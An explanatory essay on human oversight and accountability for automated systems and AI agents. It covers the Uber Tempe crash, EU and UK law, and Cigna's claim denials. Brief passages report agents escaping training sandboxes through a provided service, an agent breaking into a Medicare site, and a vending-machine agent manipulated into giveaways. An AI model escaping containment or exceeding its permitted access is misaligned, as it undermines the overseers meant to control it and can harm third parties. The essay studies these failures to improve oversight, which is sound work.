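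OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company contains models during training. Each model runs in a sandbox with restricted privileges, inside a virtual machine that separates it from the underlying computer, and the whole cluster has no connection to the internet. OpenAI tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. It adds monitoring because the July incident showed that sandboxes alone were not enough. Agents reached the internet through a flaw in a service that OpenAI had provided inside the test environment, which means any service an agent can use is a possible way out.

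### When stopping the agent is not enough

Such barriers suit training better than everyday work, because an agent that books travel or deals with suppliers has to access systems its owner doesn't control. Critics of relying on shutdown and rollback point out that stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already started elsewhere.

Suppose a purchasing agent orders the wrong parts from a supplier. The supplier's agent accepts the order, buys materials from a third company and books a lorry. When someone stops the purchasing agent an hour later, the order still stands. The buyer can restore its database to the previous day's version, but this would only delete its record of the order, which the supplier still expects it to pay for. To reverse the mistake, the buyer has to ask for a cancellation, and each of the other companies has to agree.

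Reid and colleagues describe how control weakens as agents cross such boundaries. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can stop them all. When several organisations share a platform, each can stop only its own agents and depends on agreed rules for the rest. On the open internet, there may be no common authority. Their report is an analytical framework and doesn't measure how often shutdowns fail for this reason. The Medicare breach fits the pattern, since OpenAI could stop its agent and change its training, but only the Australian government could repair the site.

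Regulators may not be able to step in quickly when overseers don't respond. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that regulators now rely on intermittent oversight, which does not equip them to intervene in agents' actions where necessary.

The objection is strongest against plans that treat a stop button as a complete remedy. Stopping an agent still prevents its next action. Nobody at Knight could simply take back the trades, but stopping 40 minutes sooner would have avoided most of them. But the less an organisation can undo, the more it has to control before an action leaves its own systems. The buyer in the example could hold every order above a certain value for an hour before sending it, or agree with the supplier that an agent's orders become binding only after a person confirms them. Both measures delay every large order, including the correct ones,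 and the second works only with suppliers who have accepted the same terms.

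## Who is answerable when the overseer could not prevent harm

When nobody can undo a harm, the people affected want to know who is answerable for it. The person on duty may have had only seconds to act, a misleading display or no power to stop the system, but is still the obvious candidate. An accountability gap exists if nobody who had real influence over the harm has to answer for it.

### How an accountability gap arises

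Suppose a company's AI agents send one reviewer 40 requests an hour, twice as many as the reviewer can check carefully. The reviewer approves a command that deletes a customer's records, and later says there was no time to read it properly. The manager who set the pace wasn't in the room and points out that the reviewer approved the command. The agent's developer says the company decided what the agent could access. The agent can't pay compensation, and its explanation of why it ran the command may be wrong.

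People are causally responsible for a harm if something they did or failed to do helped cause it. They are morally responsible if they deserve blame for it, which usually requires that they could have known better and acted differently. They are legally responsible if a court or regulator can punish them or make them pay. In the example, the reviewer, manager and developer all helped cause the loss. The manager may deserve more blame than the reviewer, and the company may owe the customer compensation even if none of its employees deserves blame.

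The Uber crash in Tempe shows how much these kinds of responsibility can differ. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system was approaching at about 44 miles an hour. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

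| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back from braking | Looking down |
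| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |

The system detected Herzberg in plenty of time but never identified that she was crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving towards the car's lane. Its designers had also not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

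When the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber had reduced false alarms by relying on the operator to handle emergencies that the system did not.

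*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. Nobody could have responded usefully to an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, but Vasquez's job was to watch the road without waiting for one. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

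Vasquez looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads that night, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Records showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers disputed this, saying that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. She wasn't watching the road in either version, but an employee distracted by work messages would deserve less blame than one watching television.

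### Decisions made before the crash

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded anything unusual. Uber then gave operators a tablet that made recording easier and combined the two jobs, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator had to watch the road with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, but also had to look away at times to use the tablet. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber made the change less than five months before the crash, and that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

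Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its self-driving system was active. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes were not able to prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The Volvo braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. By December 2018, Uber had solved both problems and was testing with Volvo's braking system on.

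Uber prohibited operators from using phones and had a camera facing them, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, so watching just one hour of each operator's recordings a week would have taken each supervisor about 16 hours. Uber knew that phone use was a problem, because it had caught 18 operators breaking the rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, although she had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

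Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite lacking experience in safety management.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. An analysis on the website Visual Expert argues that the probable-cause finding contradicts the NTSB's own evidence that people who supervise self-driving cars perform worse than ordinary drivers. But an operator's inattention can cause a crash even if the employer should have expected it, and the NTSB investigates causes without assigning blame or legal liability.

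### One prosecution and one settlement

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber, so they passed the case to another county. In a one-page letter, that county's chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but did not explain why. Polk then returned the case to Maricopa County so its prosecutors could consider other charges.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR reports that her lawyer asked the court to consider Uber's share of the blame, including its decision to put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's only job was to keep her eyes on the road.

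Uber had settled with Herzberg's family less than two weeks after the crash, which removed the chance that a lawsuit would set a precedent on who is liable for self-driving cars (Fortune, 2018). In *Why Wasn't Uber Charged in a Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash* (Marshall), the law professor Ryan Calo explains why such an outcome may feel unsatisfying. A civil case would have set Uber against the victim's family, whereas in a criminal case the other side is the public, and the court might have had to consider what it means to build faulty technology.

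### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) offers an explanation for why blame falls on people like Vasquez. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation and the people who designed and managed it.

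One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, and the readings it did have misled operators into thinking there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Early news coverage emphasised human error, although managers had ignored recurring problems with a filter and the control room made the fault hard to see.

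Elish mentions the Tempe crash as a case where the safety driver, Vasquez, might face charges, and prosecutors later charged Vasquez but not Uber. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who acted on false information, Vasquez had a clear view of the road and a working brake. She had more control than the term "moral crumple zone" suggests, so some of the blame was fair.

Elish's account is more convincing about the people who did not face charges. It allows for the operator being partly at fault, and Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island contributed to the accident. In the Tempe case, it implies that Vasquez should answer for looking away, the managers for removing the second operator and neglecting the recordings, and the designers for the braking delay.

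### When nobody could have known

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. If a machine learns from experience, its makers and users may be unable to do either. This creates a "responsibility gap", which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

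Elish would therefore say that some people had real influence over a failure but were not blamed for it, whereas for Matthias there may be no suitable person to blame, because operators, managers and designers all lacked the necessary foresight or control.

Matthias's argument explains little about Tempe. Nobody could have predicted exactly how the system would classify Herzberg from moment to moment, but Uber knew that a system still in development would make mistakes. It also knew that people cross roads outside crosswalks, and it used motorised dummies to train its operators for such pedestrians, yet it did not design its software to anticipate them. People at Uber also chose to discard an object's earlier positions, delay braking and switch off Volvo's system. They did not need to foresee the particular crash to be responsible for the danger these choices created.

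AI agents fit Matthias's argument better because they can find ways of doing a task that nobody suggested. For example, OpenAI did not ask its agent to break into the Medicare site, but it chose to run the agent without the usual safeguards. An agent's action can be a surprise even when the decision to leave the agent unsupervised was clearly risky.

### What makes human control meaningful

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions that a system must meet to be under the kind of control that would prevent a responsibility gap. Their account draws on "guidance control", an idea from the free will debate that ties responsibility to how well someone's behaviour responds to reasons.

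The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that the outcome always be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and their own responsibility for its effects.

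Uber's car failed the tracking condition. Its builders presumably wanted it not to hit pedestrians, yet it detected a pedestrian crossing the road and did not respond appropriately. Having a human in the driver's seat was therefore not enough to put the car under meaningful human control. A system with no one at the controls could still meet the condition if it reliably responded to the right reasons.

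The tracing condition is easier to meet. Vasquez's training had covered the system's limitations, and some of Uber's engineers and managers must have understood them better. But because the condition requires only one such person, a company could try to meet it by naming only an operator. In Tempe, tracing the crash only to Vasquez would leave out the people who decided that she should work alone.

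The account implies that designers have a duty to build a system that responds to people's reasons for using it safely. Managers have to ensure that somebody understands the system well enough to answer for it. An operator is suited to answer for it only if they have that understanding and enough control to act on it.

### Can the company answer instead?

Critics reply that responsibility gaps are rarer than philosophers suggest, because organisations can be liable even when no individual is clearly to blame. The SEC could penalise Knight Capital for its trading losses without deciding which programmer or manager was most at fault. In many legal systems, employers must also pay for harm their employees negligently cause at work.

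This reply is strong on compensation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family without their having to identify the engineer who chose the braking delay. But the terms are confidential, and the settlement did not require the people behind the delay or the removal of the second operator to justify their decisions in court. The NTSB partly made up for this by explaining those decisions to the public, but it had no power to punish anyone, and federal law bars the use of its report as evidence in suits for damages.

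Another objection is that excusing operators would make them less careful. An operator who expected no consequences for streaming a show might be more likely to do it, and the NTSB's findings suggest that an attentive operator could have saved Herzberg's life. But punishment deters people only if they expect to be caught. Uber dismissed some operators for using phones, yet it rarely checked the recordings. After the crash, it installed a camera that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when an operator looks away for several seconds. This makes detection far more likely, and the chime can also help an operator whose attention has drifted.

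If the prospect of blame makes operators careful, it should make managers careful too. Suppose a second operator costs $60,000 a year for each car and reduces the annual chance of a fatal crash by one percentage point (these figures are invented). If such a crash would cost the company $10 million, the second operator prevents an average loss of $100,000 a year and is worth paying for. If most of the consequences fall on the driver and the victim, and the company expects to lose only $2 million, the second operator prevents an average loss to the company of $20,000 a year, and the company saves money by removing them.

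Blaming managers does not require excusing the operator, because one person's responsibility need not reduce another's. In a statement attached to the NTSB report, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, criticised the operator, the pedestrian, Uber and the federal regulator for the same crash.

### People who approve an agent's actions

A person who approves an AI agent's command is in some ways easier to blame than Vasquez, because the agent waits for an answer before acting. If a developer approves a command that plainly deletes a live database, it seems fair to hold them partly responsible.

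In Anthropic's planted-command experiment, about 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. A company that relies on approvals should expect a mistake that most people make. The result doesn't excuse everyone who failed to read the command, but the company can't easily claim that one unusually careless employee defeated a sound safeguard.

The developer has a better excuse if the approval prompt hides the danger, as when a routine-looking command runs a harmful script. They could read the script, but few people could do that for hundreds of requests a day. Reid and colleagues explain that approval checkpoints can be part of the harness, the software that turns a model's output into actions. Whoever designs and configures the harness therefore influences what the person is asked to approve and how much they know about it.

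With agents, different companies often make these decisions. One develops the model, another builds it into a product, and a third uses the product. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem". They argue that agents widen the gaps in what these companies know, and that requiring the companies at the start of the chain to disclose information is not enough to solve the problem. The company using the product may receive pages of documentation and still be unable to predict what the agent will do with the company's files and customers.

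Responsibility for even a small failure can be divided among many people. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. The model was easy for users to manipulate, and it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Anthropic developed the model, other people decided how much money and freedom it had, and any user who talked it into a giveaway also contributed. Nobody had to approve each sale, so there was no obvious operator to blame. Requiring someone to approve sales would have created one, but it would not have made the model any harder to manipulate.

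When agents from several organisations interact and cause harm, there may be nobody who could have prevented it. Reid and colleagues try to identify who can control each risk, and find some risks that no existing organisation can control. Blaming the person who approved the first step would not give anyone that control. The organisations would need to agree in advance who can intervene and who pays for the harm if nobody intervenes.

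### Matching responsibility to control

These cases show that a person's responsibility should match the time, information and authority they had. If they had too little of any of these to prevent the harm, they should not be blamed for failing to do so, unless they caused the shortage.

That exception matters in the Tempe crash. Vasquez didn't see Herzberg in time because she was looking down, so her lack of information is a weak excuse. She had a clear view, a working brake and probably enough time, which makes her answerable for not watching the road. But she had no authority to restore the second operator or turn on Volvo's braking system, and she could not have used a 0.2-second warning.

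The managers had months to reconsider using one operator. They knew that other operators had used phones, they could check recordings, and they had the authority to put a second person back in the car. If they did not know how often operators looked away, that was largely because they had not checked. The designers had time to test how the system handled people crossing outside a crosswalk. They should answer for the braking delay to the extent that they could change it or warn someone who could.

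The test is most useful before anything goes wrong. A company can write down how long an overseer will have for each decision, what they will see and what they can stop, then compare this with what the job requires. If a reviewer has half the time that a careful review takes, the manager who set that pace should answer for the mistakes that a careful review would have prevented.

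## What the law requires of human oversight

Few laws require a company to check whether an overseer has the time, information and authority the job needs. Most oversight rules require a suitable person who can intervene, but they rarely limit how much that person has to review or set a standard for the quality of the review.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides the duty of human oversight between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for listed purposes such as hiring, education and credit scoring.

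The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the Act's current text, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

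The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk even when used as instructed.

But Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A bank could give a trained employee 40 loan applications a day or 400, and a regulator who objected to 400 would have to argue that it left the employee without the "necessary support". IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. Such a chart can identify the overseer without showing whether they have time to do the job.

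Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that the duty falls on the provider, although the deployer controls several causes of the bias, including workload. They also fear that providers will do no more than tell overseers that the bias exists. In the flight simulator experiments, training people about automation bias did not reduce the errors they made when the computer raised no alert.

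Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that providers should have to take measures that actually reduce automation bias, and that deployers should share the duty where they control the causes of that bias. The Act doesn't state either requirement explicitly, so a court could disagree.

A breach would also be hard to prove. One wrong approval doesn't show automation bias, because careful reviewers make mistakes too. A regulator would need many decisions and a correct answer for each, and sometimes people disagree about the correct answer. In an example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a provider treats its hiring system as fair if it selects every group at a rate at least 80% of the most successful group's. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. But an overseer could reasonably decide that a difference of one person doesn't show discrimination.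 Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the working conditions and check the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention.

None of these duties applies yet. They will apply to the listed uses from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The duties were originally due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026, but amendments that took effect on July 27 of that year postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

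The amendments also weakened a separate duty to train staff who work with any kind of AI. Companies previously had to ensure that these staff were sufficiently AI-literate, but now they only have to take measures to support their AI literacy. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* contains the updated text, which leaves the staffing requirement for high-risk systems unchanged.

### Two people for a biometric match

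Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a railway station with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

The two-person crews in the flight simulator experiments showed that a second person doesn't always reduce errors. A blurred photograph that misleads one person may well mislead the other. Requiring separate checks could help, but the preamble to the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

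EU or national law can waive the second check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider the check disproportionate. A false match in these settings could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so some of the people with the most to lose may not get this protection.

### AI agents outside the high-risk rules

Articles 14 and 26 don't cover every dangerous use of AI. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, but one that writes software normally would not, even if it could delete a company's database. Gardhouse and colleagues also find the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

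### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

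The word "solely" might let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. To prevent this, guidelines that EU data protection authorities revised in 2018 require oversight to be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The person reviewing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score, and it outlined its method but kept the details secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

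The CJEU ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could avoid Article 22, and the applicant might never get an explanation, because the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

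This shifts attention from whether a person signed the decision to how much the score determined it. The result depended on a factual finding about how lenders used the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If a bank approved a third of applicants with low scores after looking into their circumstances, the score might not count as a decision. The judgment sets no percentage at which the score would count as one.

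But a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that human involvement is nominal, just as the 97% approval rate among Claude Code users doesn't prove they are careless. To tell a careful bank employee from one who never looks, a regulator would need to know what the employee read, how long they took, and what happened when the score was wrong.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if the provider and deployer have met their oversight duties under the AI Act. For example, a bank might train its employees, warn them about automation bias and let them override scores, but still refuse nearly everyone with a low score.

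The EU is now negotiating changes to the GDPR. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) criticised the European Commission's proposal to move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft by member states dropped that proposal, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. Member states approved their negotiating text in October 2026, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the European Parliament had not yet adopted a position. Article 22 still applies as the court interpreted it.

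### British and American rules

The United Kingdom, by contrast, has loosened its requirements. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now make most significant decisions without human involvement, provided they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

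The British law defines an automated decision more clearly. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so a token approval should not count. When judging whether involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning automated analysis of someone's characteristics or behaviour. The law doesn't specify how much involvement is meaningful, but it lets ministers make regulations on what qualifies.

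The US Department of Defense sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. The directive requires these weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". A commander may exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and against what kinds of target to use the weapon, so a person doesn't have to approve each shot.

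The directive's requirements for testing and training are more detailed than those in the privacy laws. The military must test weapons under realistic conditions, train the operators, and give them controls they can readily understand. A weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or prompt an operator for further input.

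US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before the military uses it. It exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or mass attacks. In such an attack, one person may have only seconds to judge each of dozens of incoming missiles. The exemption therefore covers some of the situations where an overseer is most likely to be outnumbered, although the directive's testing and training requirements still apply.

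### A doctor's approval in 1.2 seconds

A required approval can involve very little review. In March 2023, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna had a system, called PxDx, that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. The system flagged treatments that did not match a list of accepted diagnoses. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

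Many states require insurers' medical directors to review patient files, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. The article also reports that a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims at once. At 1.2 seconds per claim, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 15,000 hours if a doctor spent three minutes on each. A doctor had approved each denial, but the approval was not evidence that the doctor had considered the patient's case.

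Cigna said ProPublica's report was "riddled with factual errors" (Becker's Payer Issues, *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*). According to The Hospitalist, Cigna said it uses the technology to check billing codes for standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster.

If Cigna is right that these were simple coding checks, opening the file might have added little. But then the doctor's approval also added little, and the company could not reasonably present it as a medical judgement. If the claims did need medical judgement, an average of 1.2 seconds was far too short. That average shows that the doctors were not reviewing each patient's case, though it doesn't show how many denials were wrong.

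Two Cigna members sued the company in California in July 2023, alleging that it had failed to review claims thoroughly and fairly. A US House of Representatives committee also asked Cigna for documents. The committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans for older and disabled people) appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to ProPublica.

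These refusals are a different category from the PxDx denials, and people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the 80% figure can't be applied to all of Cigna's decisions. But the figure shows a weakness in laws that provide human review only on request, as Britain's now does for most automated decisions. If one person in five asks for a review, the reviewer never sees the other four decisions, even if they are unfair.

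Under a California law in force since January 2025, insurers may not let AI deny care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. This makes it much harder to defend a denial by a doctor who never opened the file. But the law sets no minimum time for this review, so an inspector would still need records of what the doctor looked at.

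### Green's case against oversight rules

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that such failures are a predictable result of how governments regulate algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some emphasised a person's discretion to override the algorithm, and others required meaningful human involvement.

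Green's first objection is that these policies assume a person can judge how good an algorithm is, spot its mistakes and override it at the right times. The research Green reviewed suggests that people generally can't do this reliably, and the later experiments on automation bias give similar grounds for doubt.

The second objection is that oversight rules can make flawed systems seem acceptable. Suppose a welfare agency wants to use an algorithm that often wrongly accuses claimants of fraud. If the law requires only that an official approve each accusation, the agency can adopt the algorithm, point to the official as a safeguard and blame that person when an accusation is wrong. Without the official, the agency would have to defend the algorithm.

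Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using any algorithm for the decision in question and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could proceed only after democratic approval. The welfare agency would therefore have to show that its officials catch false accusations before it used the algorithm to accuse anyone.

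One reply is that people's ability to oversee AI varies too much to support a general conclusion. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than inexperienced ones, and people caught dangerous actions by AI agents far more often in some tests than in others. This variation is a fair objection to the claim that human oversight never works, but it supports Green's demand for evidence about the particular task and the people doing it.

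A more serious problem with the proposal is delay. While testing and public approval go on, people continue to make the decisions without the algorithm. They make mistakes too, so the delay does harm if the algorithm would have been better. Public approval also suits government agencies better than private companies, which make many of the decisions that the AI Act and GDPR cover. A regulator could still require a private insurer to test its reviewers without putting its software to a public vote.

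### Making the duty testable

The AI Act already requires oversight to be effective, so one way to meet part of Green's demand is to define a test for effectiveness. European and international standards bodies are developing standards that could help. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two approaches in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*

An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. A checklist is cheap, but a company could pass it while its overseers missed most errors. The auditor could instead watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and correct the system accurately. Cigna's doctors might have passed a checklist on qualifications and authority, but a test that included claims the system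 had wrongly flagged would have shown whether they ever disagreed with it.

Langer and colleagues warn that such tests need time and expertise, and that results from one workplace may not apply to another. A company might have to repeat the tests after changing the system or its staff. The results can also be imprecise. If an overseer catches 40 of 50 errors in a test, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 67% to 89%, so an auditor couldn't be sure that they met a legal minimum of 75%.

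Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for example by testing overseers when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would save money, but it would miss cases where the paperwork looks clear but the oversight is poor. Random tests could catch some of these. They also mention that a standard could limit how long someone works as an overseer without a change of task.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to update their methods as evidence improved. This is more flexible than putting a fixed number in the law, but companies could disagree about what the research requires. Langer and colleagues point out that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and small companies may struggle to tell whether they comply.

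### Limits the laws leave out

None of these laws sets a maximum workload, a minimum review time or a required catch rate for overseers of AI. They differ in how far they address overseers who are outnumbered, passive or absent.

| Law or policy | Outnumbered | Passive | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Indirectly, by requiring "necessary support" | Partly, through training and awareness of automation bias | Partly, by requiring a way to stop the system and people assigned to oversee it |
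| GDPR, Article 22 | Indirectly, if reviewers are too busy to influence decisions | Indirectly, because token approval doesn't count | Directly, by prohibiting solely automated decisions, with exceptions |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Indirectly, if reviewers are too busy to be meaningfully involved | Indirectly, because involvement must be meaningful | Partly, by letting people ask for human intervention |
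| US Directive 3000.09 | Partly, through realistic testing | Partly, through training and clear controls | Partly, by limiting what a weapon may do without further input |
| California's insurance law | No | Partly, by requiring a review of the individual case | Directly, by requiring a licensed professional to decide |

Courts could still derive limits from broad wording. A court might decide that a reviewer with 400 cases a day lacks the "necessary support", or that 1.2 seconds is too short for meaningful involvement. But the employer wouldn't know the limit in advance, and a court might not consider the question until someone had been harmed.

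Lawmakers have set numerical limits for similar work. People who screen cervical smears look through a microscope for rare abnormal cells among many normal ones. In the United States, federal rules allow each person to examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours. Anyone who examines the full 100 must take at least eight hours, an average of nearly five minutes per slide. Laboratories may not treat the maximum as a performance target. They must recheck at least 10% of the cases that staff judged negative, and staff must take an annual test with a pass mark of 90%.

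A single limit would not work for every overseer of AI, because a loan application takes longer to check than a spelling correction. Regulators could set different limits for different jobs, or require each deployer to set one based on a test of its own reviewers. The laboratory rules prevent an employer from assigning 1,000 slides a day, and the rechecks and annual tests help show whether staff are missing too much. They still can't guarantee that someone looks carefully at every slide.

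## How organisations make oversight effective

An employer can limit an overseer's workload without waiting for a law to require it. It can also change staffing, shifts and who checks whose work, which an overseer can't. The best evidence on these measures comes from airports, hospitals and aviation, where people have done similar jobs for decades.

### Workload limits and extra staff

A company that limits reviewers' workload also needs a rule for requests above the limit. It might decide that a reviewer who takes three minutes per request should get no more than 16 an hour. If the seventeenth request then goes through unreviewed, the limit protects the reviewer from overload but doesn't protect the people the request affects. Air traffic managers hold flights on the ground when too many would enter a controller's airspace at once. A company can do the same by pausing some of its agents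 when the queue is full.

An organisation can also call in extra staff. In the earlier example where an expired password stopped 40 agents, a single reviewer needed two hours to answer them all. If three colleagues joined after ten minutes, they would finish in under 40 minutes in total. But the colleagues would need the same training and access as the regular reviewer, and their own work would have to wait.

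The main cost is paying for time that looks idle. At 16 requests an hour, the reviewer has nothing to review for 96 minutes of an eight-hour day. A manager under pressure to save money may see this spare time as waste, but the queue would grow quickly without it.

### Rotation, breaks and practice

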